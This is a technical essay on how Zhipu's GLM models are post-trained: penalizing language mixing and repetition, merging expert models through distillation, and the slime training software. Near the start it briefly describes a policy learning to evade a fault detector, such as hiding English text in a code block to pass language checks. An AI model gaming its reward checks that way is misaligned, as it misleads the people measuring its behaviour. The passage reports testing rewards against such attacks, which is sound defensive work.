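This is another advantage of trigger prompts, but it is lost if the same faulty detector selects them. A repetition detector that flags refrains would select requests for songs as triggers, and training would then teach the model to stop writing choruses. Someone should therefore read the flagged responses before training, which is manageable for a few hundred prompts.

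A policy can also learn to evade a detector. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tested their reward program against 28 attacks before using it to train a model that already reasoned in Greek. One attack put English text inside a code block, which language checks usually skip. The tests exposed three flaws in the draft reward, one of which gave full marks to fluent reasoning that contained no calculation.

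### Why reinforcement learning produces language mixing

Language mixing became well known through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which sometimes combined English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek had trained it with rewards for correct answers and a basic format. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company added a reward for its successor, R1, equal to the share of words in the target language. A 1,000-word chain of thought with 50 foreign words scores 0.95 instead of 1. GRPO's normalization magnifies this small difference when the responses in a group otherwise score the same.

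A reward for correct answers does not restrict which language the policy reasons in. Li and colleagues examined checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during GRPO training. At the start, 25% of its responses to English mathematics problems mixed languages. These responses scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.28 for the others. GRPO reinforces above-average responses, so mixing spread, and by step 1,800 every response mixed languages. This evidence is weak because the percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small sample, and because the mixed responses scored slightly lower than the others at step 1,200.

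Results from released models fit the same explanation. Li and colleagues found language mixing in 15% of answers to Chinese problems from a Qwen base model, 9% from its instruction-tuned version, and 77% from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model trained with rewards for correct answers. Training on human preferences seems to discourage mixing, so Holistic RL may already reduce it in GLM-4.5, while Reasoning RL probably increases it.

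The effect can be much larger in languages with less training data. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained small models with GRPO on translated school mathematics. A Llama model's share of Ukrainian words in its Ukrainian answers fell from 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. The same model's share of Chinese words in its Chinese answers fell only from 95.5% to 94.1%. Harder problems also increased switching. A Qwen model trained on easy Korean problems kept 94% of its words in Korean, but adding hard problems reduced this to 14.5%. Most of GLM-4.5's pre-training documents are in English or Chinese, so a test of its language mixing should include other languages.

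Training on correctness doesn't always have this effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek, then trained it with reinforcement learning that gave no reward for using Greek. The share of its reasoning in Greek still stayed at about 98%. The reinforcement learning used only 2,000 prompts, so a longer run might have ended differently.

Measured fault rates also depend on whether they cover the reasoning or only the final answer. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages mainly in their reasoning and usually answer in the user's language. Zhipu's team doesn't specify whether its figure of less than 1% includes the reasoning.

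### Whether a language penalty costs accuracy

Several studies have added a reward for staying in one language. The largest downside appears in *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), where models trained without such a reward had stopped reasoning in the training language altogether.

| Study | Effect on language | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 7-billion-parameter model | Stable instead of deteriorating | Similar in mathematics, slightly lower in coding |
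| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Ukrainian mathematics | Almost no switch to English | Modest drop |
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Korean general knowledge | Korean words rise from 71.6% to 75.2% | 31.5% to 31.0% |
| *Beyond English-Centric Training*, German | Consistency rises from 0% to as much as 99.9% | Clear drop |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek | No real change (98.2% and 98.0%) | No change (77.2%) |

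Preventing language mixing seems to reduce accuracy mostly when it keeps a model from using its stronger language. When Li and colleagues blocked English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese prompts, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points on a standard mathematics test but rose on problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, where it was stronger in Chinese. In *Logic-RL* (2025), which trained a model on logic puzzles, responses that mixed languages had lower rewards.

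Removing a stray Chinese word from an English answer should therefore do little or no harm. Banning language switches during the reasoning is riskier, especially for hard problems in less common languages. The team doesn't say whether its penalties apply to the reasoning, the answer or both.

### Why reasoning models repeat themselves

Repetition became less common as models grew and their training data improved. It returned with reasoning models, according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), which points to training examples full of backtracking and reflection. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested. These models got stuck repeating statements more often than base or instruction-tuned models did, typically after a burst of reflective sentences.

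Reinforcement learning can encourage this kind of reflection. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. This plausibly also makes loops more likely, but the evidence is indirect.

GRPO's loss averaging may also contribute to repetition. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 10,000-token loop gets a twentieth of the weight of one in a 500-token response. In code training, Zhipu's team found that weighting all tokens equally sped up learning and suppressed repetitive samples. The team doesn't say whether Pathology RL uses this method.

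Penalizing endless loops should rarely hurt accuracy, since a response that reaches the length limit usually has no final answer. But a crude penalty could also discourage useful double-checking. In *Logic-RL*, responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" had higher rewards, although those containing "recheck" had lower ones.

Other ways to reduce repetition don't depend on finding a mixed group. The team removes repetitive responses from its supervised fine-tuning data. Unlikelihood training, an older method, directly lowers the probability of repeated text.

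### From trigger prompts to ordinary use

Zhipu's team states that Pathology RL further lowers the remaining fault rates, but a lower rate on trigger prompts wouldn't show that faults become rarer in ordinary use. In the example with 100,000 prompts, the real triggers cause 38% of all faults. If training eliminated all of those faults but changed nothing else, the overall rate would fall from 0.8% to 0.5%. The benefit could be larger, since the model uses the same parameters for every prompt and a loop in a geometry proof may have the same cause as one in a travel plan. But the policy might learn something narrower, such as avoiding loops only in geometry.

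The fault rate on trigger prompts can appear to fall even if training has no effect. In the same example, the prompts with at least one fault in eight responses average a 16% fault rate in those responses. Fresh responses from the same untrained model would have a rate of only 6%, because many of the prompts were selected for faults that occurred by chance. The team would need new responses from the untrained model to measure the starting fault rate.

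A convincing test would use a random sample of ordinary prompts not used in training. With one response per prompt, it would take about 11,000 responses from each model to detect a drop in the fault rate from 0.8% to 0.5% (at 80% power and the usual 5% significance level). The sampling settings would have to match those in real use, because DeepSeek found that always choosing the most probable token increases repetition. People would also need to check some of the responses, including ones the detector passed.

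Kirouane and Petrocheilos provide a good example of how to run such a test. They fixed their success criteria before training and used 5,156 separate test questions. They also trained a control model on random rewards, since random rewards alone can improve Qwen models. In this table, a "leak" means the answer appeared in the reasoning section.

| Training | Requested answer line missing | Answer leaked |
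|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 3.53% |
| Random rewards | 22.1% | 3.61% |
| Rewards for correctness, format and finishing in time | 2.5% | 0.00% |

The control barely changed, so the improvement almost certainly came from the rewards. None of the 5,156 responses had a leak, so the true leak rate on such questions is probably below 0.06%. The study used only one model and one run per reward, and the faults it trained against were much more common than Zhipu's. Even at a leak rate of 3.5%, about a quarter of groups of eight responses contain a fault, so ordinary prompts produced enough faults for training. The study supports using simple rules to train against output faults, but it doesn't test trigger prompts.

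*GLM-5* doesn't mention Pathology RL. It lists "language disfluencies" among the general errors to minimize but doesn't explain how the team handles rare ones. Users of GLM-5 models later reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of a company blog post. Zhipu linked these faults to heavy load and addressed them by improving its systems. Tests without that load could easily miss such faults, so measuring what users get also requires samples from the live service.

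## Merging the expert models into one model

Merging GLM-4.5's reasoning, agent and chat experts into one model could undo some of the effects of General RL if the merge comes afterward. *GLM-4.5* is unclear about the order, and the team changed the design for GLM-5 and again for GLM-5.2.

### Expert training and unified training

In the first stage, expert training, each expert starts with supervised fine-tuning on a small set of responses with long chains of reasoning. This "cold start" teaches it basic chat, reasoning and tool use, so that it produces at least some good responses for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Reinforcement learning then improves each expert in its own domain.

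In the second stage, unified training, the team returns to the base model and fine-tunes it on millions of samples from the experts. The samples cover reasoning, general chat, agent tasks and long documents, and can be up to 128,000 tokens long. The team calls this self-distillation, since the experts are versions of the same model. The merged model learns from the experts only by imitating their text, so it doesn't inherit the parameter changes that reinforcement learning made in them.

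Some samples include written-out reasoning and others answer directly, because simple messages such as greetings don't need long reasoning. Training on both kinds gives GLM-4.5 its thinking and direct-response modes. The team balanced the two kinds but doesn't give the ratio.

### Filtering the experts' outputs

The team uses rejection sampling, which means generating responses and keeping only those that pass certain checks. It applies four filters:

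- The first removes responses that are repetitive, too short or cut off, or that have an invalid reasoning format.
- For questions with an objective answer, the second checks that the response is correct.
- For subjective questions, reward models select the responses.
- For tool use, the fourth checks that the calls follow the protocol and that the task reaches the expected end state.

Filtering can make the merged model better than the expert it imitates, because the filter passes only correct solutions. If an expert solves a problem 60% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of four attempts passes.

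In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), Xie, Friedman and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained small experts, merged them, and calculated how much of the experts' improvement the merged model recovered. If an expert raises a score from 50 to 70 and the merged model reaches 68, it has recovered 90%. For a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, keeping only successful responses raised recovery by 6.5 percentage points in one set of domains and 7.0 in another.

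Those filters checked for success, so the result supports Zhipu's checks for correct answers and completed tasks more than its reward-model filter. If the reward model overrates long answers, the filter will favor them too, and the merged model will learn to write them before General RL begins, assuming that stage comes later.

For agent tasks, the team also built training data automatically. It collected agent software and real tools and had language models invent tasks that used them. "Existing" language models attempted the tasks, with another model playing the user where needed. Several AI judges evaluated each attempt, and the team kept only the successful ones. Some of the agent data may therefore come from models other than Zhipu's own agent expert.

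### Two experiments on the training data

The team discarded the half of the prompts with the shortest responses, which raised mathematics and science scores by 2–4%. Generating four responses for each remaining prompt added another 1–2%.

Response length serves here as an easy-to-compute measure of difficulty. The model can probably already solve a problem that takes the expert 300 tokens, while it can learn more from one that takes 20,000. But length also reflects wordiness, so the method could favor prompts that the expert answers at unnecessary length.

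If training starts with 100 prompts and one response each, the first change leaves 50 responses, and the second raises that to 200, twice the original number. The first gain is more impressive because the model improved with less training data. Part of the second gain may come simply from more training.

The team doesn't name the tests or the model it used, or say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. It reports gains only for mathematics and science. Applying the same rule to general chat would be a mistake, because many everyday questions are best answered briefly, and dropping those prompts would teach the model to be long-winded.

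### The agent expert's training loop

Reinforcement learning on agent tasks is slow, because the model has to search the web or run software before it gets a reward. The team therefore alternates it with supervised fine-tuning:

1. It trains the cold-start model with reinforcement learning until progress levels off or the run reaches a set number of steps.
2. It replaces the original cold-start examples with responses from the improved model.
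3. It fine-tunes on those responses to get a better starting model.
4. It resumes reinforcement learning from that model, with harder tasks.

A better starting model makes reinforcement learning more efficient, because fewer groups of rollouts consist entirely of failures. Training on the improved model's responses could also discard some unwanted side effects of the previous round, as long as they don't show up in those responses. The model can't supply successful examples of tasks it still fails, so progress on those has to come from the next round of reinforcement learning. The *GLM-4.5* report says the loop improves performance further and does so efficiently, but it doesn't give the number of rounds or compare the loop with one long run.

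### What copying outputs keeps and loses

When a student model imitates an expert's responses, the loss at each position is $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, where $a$ is the expert's token and $s$ is the text before it. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) notes that, if the responses are unfiltered, minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence from the expert to the student. Given enough samples, the student would reproduce the expert's probabilities.

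In practice, each sample contains much less information than the expert has. Suppose the expert would continue a sentence with "so" 60% of the time and "but" 35%. A single response includes only one of these words, so it doesn't teach the student how good the other would have been. The samples also don't directly show what the expert has learned to avoid. If General RL taught the chat expert never to flatter the user, the student trains on thousands of answers without flattery but no examples of flattery being penalized.

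The student also trains on text the expert wrote, but later has to continue text it wrote itself. If it makes an algebra mistake that the expert never makes, it will have seen no example of how to recover. The GLM-5 team partly addresses this by keeping failed steps from agent tasks in the supervised data, without training the model to imitate them, so that it can learn from the correction that follows.

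Continuing reinforcement learning on a single model avoids this mismatch because the model learns from its own responses, but the domains can interfere with each other. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small model for phones and similar devices, gives two reasons for training separate experts. Training on all domains together must reconcile updates that may conflict, and training on them one after another may make the result depend on the order.

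A third option is to merge the weights directly. If $\theta_0$ holds the parameters of the shared starting model and $\theta_d$ those of expert $d$, the merged model has the parameters

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merge}}=\theta_0+\sum_d c_d(\theta_d-\theta_0),$$

where $c_d$ is the weight given to that expert's changes. This requires no training and uses every change the experts made, including those that don't show up in a sample of their responses. But the changes can cancel out. If the reasoning expert raised a parameter by 0.3 and the chat expert lowered it by 0.3, equal weights leave it where it started. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes the gains from merging large language models this way as less reliable and uses the method only to create a starting point for distillation.

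Training one model on the experts' outputs gave Zhipu's team control over the mixture of examples, which merging weights can't easily provide. They could filter out bad responses and choose how many samples should include reasoning. The team doesn't report trying weight merging.

### Where General RL fits

The *GLM-4.5* report puts a general-chat expert before the merge but calls General RL the final stage of post-training, which leaves three plausible readings.

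| When General RL takes place | Evidence for this reading | What could happen to its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the merge, as training for the chat expert | Every expert gets reinforcement learning, and General RL is the only kind described that suits chat | The merged model inherits them only through the chat expert's responses |
| After the merge, on the combined model | The report calls it the final stage, and places supervised fine-tuning only "at the beginning" of the second stage | No later training overwrites them, but they may come at the expense of other skills |
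| Both before and after | This fits all the statements above | The last round can repair what the merge loses |

The third reading seems most likely to me, though the report never describes two rounds. Supervised fine-tuning at the beginning of the second stage makes little sense if nothing follows it, and a chat expert trained without any reinforcement learning wouldn't fit the description of the first stage.

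The team distills the end-to-end function-calling experts into "the main model". This distillation could be part of the second-stage fine-tuning or a separate step. If it was a separate step after General RL, then General RL was not the last stage of post-training.

The order matters most for rare faults. Suppose General RL, including Pathology RL, trained only the chat expert. The merged model would then learn from reasoning and agent samples generated by experts that had never been penalized for language mixing. If, for illustration, 0.5% of 2 million such samples mixed languages, the training data would contain 10,000 examples of the fault. The four filters target repetition and invalid formats, but the report doesn't mention a filter for language mixing.

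Other developers do train general behavior before merging. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an "alignment expert" for helpfulness, safety and conversation, which the developers merge with an expert for reasoning and agent tasks. This lets them train and test each expert separately, but it relies on the merge to preserve what the alignment expert has learned.

If General RL came after the merge, no later step would overwrite the general behavior, but General RL could weaken the model's reasoning and agent skills, especially without a KL penalty. Benchmark scores and fault rates from before and after each step would show whether either kind of loss occurred, but the team publishes neither.

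### GLM-5's distillation from earlier checkpoints

For GLM-5, the team trains a single model with supervised fine-tuning, then Reasoning RL, Agentic RL and General RL. *GLM-5* says that optimizing for one objective after another can gradually degrade earlier skills, so the team adds on-policy distillation at the end to recover them.

The student generates a response, and an earlier checkpoint, acting as the teacher, evaluates every token of it. The prompts come from the teachers' own reinforcement-learning data. No reward model or test scores the response. Instead, token $t$ of response $i$ gets the advantage

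$$A_{i,t}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})},$$

where $y_{i,<t}$ is the part of the response before that token. The advantage is positive if the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does, and negative if it considers it less likely.

Suppose General RL has made the model chattier, and it is now answering a mathematics problem with the Reasoning RL checkpoint as its teacher. Here are two tokens it might generate after a line of algebra:

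| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.30 | 0.60 | log 2 = +0.69 |
| "Great" | 0.40 | 0.05 | log 0.125 = −2.08 |

Training makes "so" more likely and "Great" less likely. The advantages shrink as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. Once the student gives "so" a probability of 0.55, the advantage for "so" is only 0.09.

This advantage follows from minimizing the reverse KL divergence, which measures the difference between student and teacher on text the student writes. For a single position, with the preceding text held fixed, its gradient is

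$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}})=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(v)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)\right].$$

A second term, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)$, is zero for the same reason that GRPO can subtract a baseline. The log-ratio in this gradient is the negative of the advantage, so reinforcing tokens by their advantage reduces the divergence.

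### One response per prompt

Standard GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, so with only one response per prompt, the advantage would always be zero. Distillation compares with the teacher instead, so the team uses a group size of 1 and a batch size of 1,024.

Reasoning RL used a group size of 32 and a batch size of 32. If batch size counts prompts, as seems likely, Reasoning RL and distillation both used 1,024 responses per update, but distillation drew them from 1,024 different prompts instead of 32, which gave each update much broader coverage.

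The teacher's probability for the sampled token alone is a noisy signal. If the student had written "so", the update would have contained no direct information about the teacher's low probability for "Great". According to SWIFT's *Knowledge Distillation*, the documentation for a training library, DeepSeek's team considered this noise a problem for its V4 model and used the teacher's full set of probabilities instead. GLM-5 has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens, so the full set would take that many numbers per position instead of one.

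Training on only the sampled token's probability can still work if the student and teacher are similar. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) argues that a student with basic skills in every domain stays close enough to its teachers to limit the noise. GLM-5's teachers are earlier checkpoints of the same model, so they are probably close enough to the student. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar setup for merging seven specialists, with one response per prompt, a batch of 512 and only the sampled token's probability.

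On-policy distillation is also poor at teaching behaviors the student almost never produces. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.001, the student generates it about once in 1,000 tries. With supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, the token would appear in half of the examples at that point. This limitation matters less for recovering lost skills than for learning new ones, and GLM-5 uses the method for recovery.

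### What protects GLM-5's general behavior

The General RL checkpoint also serves as a teacher. The student probably starts from that checkpoint, though this isn't stated. If so, the two models are identical at first, and the advantage on General RL prompts is close to zero, though not exactly zero because the team computes the two probabilities with different software. As training with the reasoning teacher changes the student, the General RL teacher begins to pull it back toward the General RL checkpoint. *Branch and Consolidate* uses a frozen copy of its own starting model in much the same way.

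This is a more direct protection than GLM-4.5 seems to have had, but it covers only the prompts in the mixture, and the team doesn't give the proportions. The student also learns the teacher's faults. If General RL taught the teacher to pad its answers, the student gets a positive advantage for padding, and no separate reward counters this. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash can combine the teacher's signal with ordinary rewards, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

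The *GLM-5* report leaves two details of its distillation unclear. The introduction describes distillation "throughout" the sequence of stages, while the methods section describes it as the final stage. The methods section also lists Reasoning RL and General RL as stages whose skills distillation recovers, but not Agentic RL. Agent tasks may be absent because each response would need a live environment, but the report gives no reason.

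### GLM-5.2 and its ten or more experts

Zhipu returned to separate experts with GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. According to ThakiCloud, which cites Zhipu's account, the team merged more than ten experts into the final model in about two days using a method called OPD.

OPD almost certainly stands for on-policy distillation, although some articles about GLM-5.2 expand it as "online preference distillation". THUDM's *On-Policy Distillation*, part of the documentation for slime, the software that ran the merge, defines it as on-policy distillation, which also matches the method in *GLM-5*.

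The documented version takes the ordinary GRPO advantage and subtracts a penalty for differing from the teacher, so it can combine learning from a teacher with learning from rewards. In THUDM's example, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 76% to 94% after learning from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The example has no comparison with a model trained to imitate the same teacher's responses, so on-policy training may not have been necessary for this improvement.

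The two days cover the merge and presumably exclude training the experts. Without the number of chips, it is hard to tell how much compute the merge used. It is also unknown whether one of the experts was a general-chat model or whether General RL came after the merge. The newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed.

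Zhipu's announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), reports that the model scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, up from 63.5 for GLM-5.1. The architecture and the long-context training had also changed, so the gain can't be attributed to the merge alone. According to Constellation Research, the next model, GLM-5.3, came from further post-training of GLM-5.2 aimed at coding and cybersecurity. It is again possible that the extra training weakened general behavior that GLM-5.2 had already learned.

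### Off-policy and on-policy distillation compared

GLM-4.5's method is off-policy, because the student trains on text generated by other models. Zhipu switched to on-policy distillation for GLM-5, but the most careful comparison of the two approaches found little difference in accuracy.

Xie and colleagues used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of experts. One set covered mathematics, instruction following and database tasks, and the other covered three kinds of agent task. They tuned each method separately, which matters because the learning rate alone changed supervised fine-tuning scores by up to 11.3 points. The table's first two columns give the share of the experts' gains that the 8-billion-parameter model recovered. The last column gives the average change on tests outside the experts' domains, across all four models and both sets.

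| Method | Mixed experts | Agent experts | Change on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert responses | 98.2% | 99.0% | −3.6 points |
| Matching the experts' full probabilities on those responses | 97.3% | 97.6% | −4.0 |
| Student responses within recorded expert conversations | 96.9% | 97.8% | −3.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 97.9% | 99.3% | −2.5 |
| Weight merging | 98.9% | 99.0% | −2.7 |
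| Joint reinforcement learning | 102.3% | 100.3% | −1.1 |

The differences in recovery between the four distillation methods are mostly within the variation between runs, but the methods use very different amounts of compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 26 GPU-hours on the mixed experts, while on-policy distillation took 383. On the agent experts, the two methods took 18 and 416 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the compute used once to generate the experts' responses, so they somewhat overstate the advantage of supervised fine-tuning.

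Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons that had favored on-policy distillation. With better tuning and filtered expert responses, the method's lead shrank in all four. It fell from 5.5 points to 0.5 in Open-MOPD, the only comparison that merged several experts, and from 34.3 to 2.8, from 6.6 to 2.8 and from 6.0 to 0.1 in the others. Three of the reruns used the final test for tuning, which makes their exact scores less reliable.

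On-policy distillation preserved other skills clearly better when the teachers were much larger than the student. With 8-billion-parameter agent experts and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, supervised fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the gains but lost 14.8 points on other tests, while on-policy distillation recovered 73.3% and lost 3.3 points. Zhipu's experts are the same size as the final model, so the equal-size results are more relevant to GLM-4.5.

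The evidence on the alternatives to distillation is mixed. Weight merging recovered 99.0% of the gains with the largest model but only 87.3% with the smallest, so it might work well for GLM-4.5, though this study included no model close to its 355 billion parameters. Joint reinforcement learning did very well in this study, but *MMVistaReason* (2026) found it weaker than on-policy distillation on reasoning about images. Its 9-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2 after joint training and 74.2 to 74.4 after on-policy distillation.

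Averages can also hide a domain that falls behind. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites a comparison of weight merging, joint reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation in which average scores differed by at most 1.4 points but scores on single benchmarks differed by up to 8.6. In *P²-MOPD* (2026), ordinary on-policy distillation recovered less than half of the gains in its worst domain. Learning how to weight the experts' parameters alongside distillation raised this to nearly 90%. Strong coding scores wouldn't show whether GLM-5.2 lagged in general chat.

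Xie and colleagues tested instruction following but didn't include a general-chat expert or measure overall answer quality. They did measure response length, which changed considerably even where accuracy didn't. For the 8-billion-parameter model, distillation made responses 23–29% shorter with the mixed experts and 22–67% longer with the agent experts. A merged chat model could therefore match its expert on benchmarks and still write noticeably different answers.

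## slime, the open-source training software

Zhipu runs its reinforcement learning on slime, an open-source program it develops. slime leaves the heavy computing to two existing programs. SGLang generates text quickly, and NVIDIA's Megatron trains models too large for a single GPU. slime passes prompts, responses, scores and weights between them. The project's README, *slime* (Zhu, Xie, Lv and colleagues, 2025), lists six models from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2 that Zhipu trained with it.

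### One training step

slime has a rollout module built around SGLang, a training module built around Megatron, and a data buffer between them. One step of General RL goes like this:

1. The data buffer supplies a batch of prompts.
2. A router spreads the prompts over the SGLang servers, which write several responses to each one. They can also record the probability of every token they choose.
3. A reward function scores the responses, and slime stores the responses and scores in the data buffer.
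4. slime converts the scores into GRPO advantages, and Megatron uses them to update the weights.
5. slime loads the new weights into SGLang, so the next batch comes from the updated model.

The last step takes some work because SGLang and Megatron store the same weights in different layouts, as Baseten's *GLM 5.3* explains.

Users can add a filter between scoring and training. THUDM's customization guide for slime, *自定义指南*, includes a ready-made filter that drops any group whose responses all have the same reward. The guide describes this as part of "dynamic sampling", and Zhipu's team probably meant the same thing by that term in its GLM-4.5 report.

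### Adding a custom reward

To use a new reward, a developer writes a function that takes a response and returns a number, then gives slime the function's location through the setting `--custom-rm-path`. Here is a simplified function for the 30-word condolence note from the section on instruction following:

```
async def custom_rm(args, sample):
    note = remove_reasoning(sample.response)
    if len(note.split()) != 30:
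        return 0.0
    return await preference_score(sample.prompt, note)
```

The developer would also have to write the two helper functions. One removes the model's reasoning, which shouldn't count towards the 30 words. The other sends the note to a reward model and returns a score from 0 to 1. Four responses might then score as follows:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Kind note, 30 words | 0.8 | +1.68 |
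| Stilted note, 30 words | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| Kind note, 41 words | 0 | −0.76 |
| Rude note, 12 words | 0 | −0.76 |

The word count acts as a gate here, so the kind 41-word note scores no higher than the rude one, and a group in which every response misses the word count provides no training signal. Adding the two scores would avoid both problems but remove the gate.

slime can also give the function a whole list of responses at once, so that a judge can compare them with each other. Another setting replaces the standard GRPO normalization, which would let a developer normalize each reward separately before adding them up.

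The built-in rewards include checks for math answers, a connection to a reward model on another server, and the constraint checks from IFBench. Anyone who trains a model on the IFBench checks can no longer use that benchmark to test the model on constraints it hasn't practiced.

### Shared or separate GPUs

Generation and training can take turns on the same GPUs or run at the same time on different ones. A single setting, `--colocate`, switches between the two, according to *slime*, a design post by LMSYS, the organization that hosts SGLang. Zhipu's team uses shared GPUs for general and reasoning tasks and separate GPUs for long agent tasks.

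Suppose four GPUs have to produce four rollouts. Three rollouts take one minute each and the fourth takes nine. Training on the batch then takes all four GPUs one minute.

With shared GPUs, three of the four finish after a minute and wait eight minutes for the last one. The batch takes 10 minutes, or 40 GPU-minutes, 24 of them idle.

When generation and training run on separate GPUs, three GPUs generate rollouts and one trains. Each generating GPU starts a new rollout as soon as it finishes one. Four rollouts need 12 GPU-minutes, so the three GPUs complete a batch every four minutes on average. The training GPU also needs four minutes per batch because it does the work that four GPUs previously shared. The system finishes a batch every four minutes instead of every ten, and no GPU sits idle.

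This example is simplified. A real GPU works on many rollouts at once, so one slow rollout leaves it mostly idle rather than completely idle. Generation and training are also rarely so well balanced.

The advantage disappears if every rollout takes one minute. Shared GPUs then need only two minutes per batch. The three-to-one split still needs four minutes because training on one GPU takes that long. An even split needs two. Separating the GPUs would therefore save no time, and the model would train on older data.

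The team keeps General RL on shared GPUs because its responses are fairly short and similar in length. *GLM-4.5* calls the shared layout "more effective" for these tasks but gives no timings.

### Training on outdated rollouts

With separate GPUs, the model changes during a rollout. In the example, Megatron updates the weights every four minutes, so the nine-minute rollout spans two or three updates. If SGLang loads each update immediately, the beginning and end of the rollout come from different versions of the model. If it doesn't, the whole rollout comes from an old version.

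This matters because GRPO assumes that it knows how likely the old policy was to write each token. With several old policies in one rollout, the team would have to store every version to calculate this exactly. For GLM-5's agent training, it uses the probabilities that SGLang recorded during generation instead. For each token, the team calculates the ratio $\rho$ of the current probability to the recorded one and multiplies the token's update by

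$$f(\rho)=\begin{cases}\rho,&1-\varepsilon_\ell<\rho<1+\varepsilon_h\\0,&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With limits of 0.7 and 6, a token whose probability has dropped from 0.30 to 0.24 is still used in training, because its ratio is 0.8. If its probability has dropped to 0.15, the ratio is 0.5 and training ignores the token. Standard clipping would still use this token if its advantage were positive.

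The team also takes three other precautions, according to *GLM-5*:

- It discards a rollout if the oldest weights behind it are too many versions out of date.
- It resets the optimizer (the part of the training software that carries information from one update to the next) whenever SGLang gets new weights.
- It trains on the exact tokens that SGLang generated. Converting them to text and back could split a word differently, so that rewards and probabilities no longer line up with the right tokens.

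Discarding old rollouts may remove some of the most useful examples, because difficult tasks tend to need long rollouts, and long rollouts are the most likely to be out of date. The team doesn't report how many rollouts it discards.

### FP8 generation and BF16 training

Even with short responses, generation takes a large part of the training time. To speed it up, Zhipu's team generates in FP8, a format with 8 bits per number, while training in BF16, which has 16. After each update, slime rounds the weights to FP8 in small blocks and sends them to SGLang.

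GLM-4.5's weights take up 710 GB in BF16 and 355 GB in FP8. To generate one token of one response, a server reads only the active parameters, which take up 64 GB in BF16 and 32 GB in FP8. Reading weights often takes longer than the calculations, so FP8 can make generation considerably faster. The team reports a significant improvement but gives no figure.

FP8 is less accurate than BF16. BF16 stores the number 0.33 as about 0.330, while a common FP8 format stores it as about 0.344. Scaling each block reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. SGLang might therefore give a token a probability of 0.30 when Megatron, using the unrounded weights, gives it 0.27. The policy that generates the responses then differs slightly from the one being trained on them, even before the first update.

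*GLM-4.5* describes slime without mentioning a correction for this mismatch. For GLM-5's Reasoning RL, the team ignores any token whose probability in Megatron is less than half or more than twice its probability in SGLang.

Small differences in software can seriously damage training. When GLM-5 writes a token, it attends only to the 2,048 earlier positions that a small component selects as most relevant. SGLang's fast selection code could choose different positions when run twice on the same input. When the team used code like this in training, performance dropped drastically after a few steps. They fixed the problem by switching to a slower PyTorch function that always makes the same choice for the same input.

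According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Zhipu reports that the log-probabilities from the two programs agree to about 0.0000001 for GLM-5.3. A probability of 0.30 in one program would be about 0.30000003 in the other. Agreement this close suggests that both programs now use the same rounded weights and calculate in the same way, but SemiAnalysis doesn't explain how Zhipu achieved it.

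### Connecting agents to slime

Training a coding agent requires a software project for it to work on, tools to run, and a way to test the result, in addition to the prompt and reward function that are enough for chat responses. Zhipu's team starts a separate Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, for each task. If one agent deletes a file or crashes its environment, the others can carry on.

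The agent software runs outside slime and requests text from a web address (an HTTP endpoint), as it would from a commercial model. Developers can therefore train a model inside the same agent software that customers use, without rewriting it. A model trained only with a simplified copy may do worse with the real software.

Different agent programs produce different records of their work. Zhipu's team converts all these records into lists of messages and stores them in a shared data pool, from which the training module takes its examples.

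For GLM-5, the team added a program that coordinates many kinds of tasks at once. Each task has its own service for generating and scoring rollouts, and the program controls how many rollouts come from each. Without this control, quick tasks would fill the training data because they finish first. The program can handle more than 1,000 rollouts at a time.

### Speeding up the slowest rollouts

GLM-5's developers concentrated on the slowest rollouts rather than the average. *GLM-5* describes several measures:

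- SGLang runs on enough machines (eight in one example) that new requests don't have to queue.
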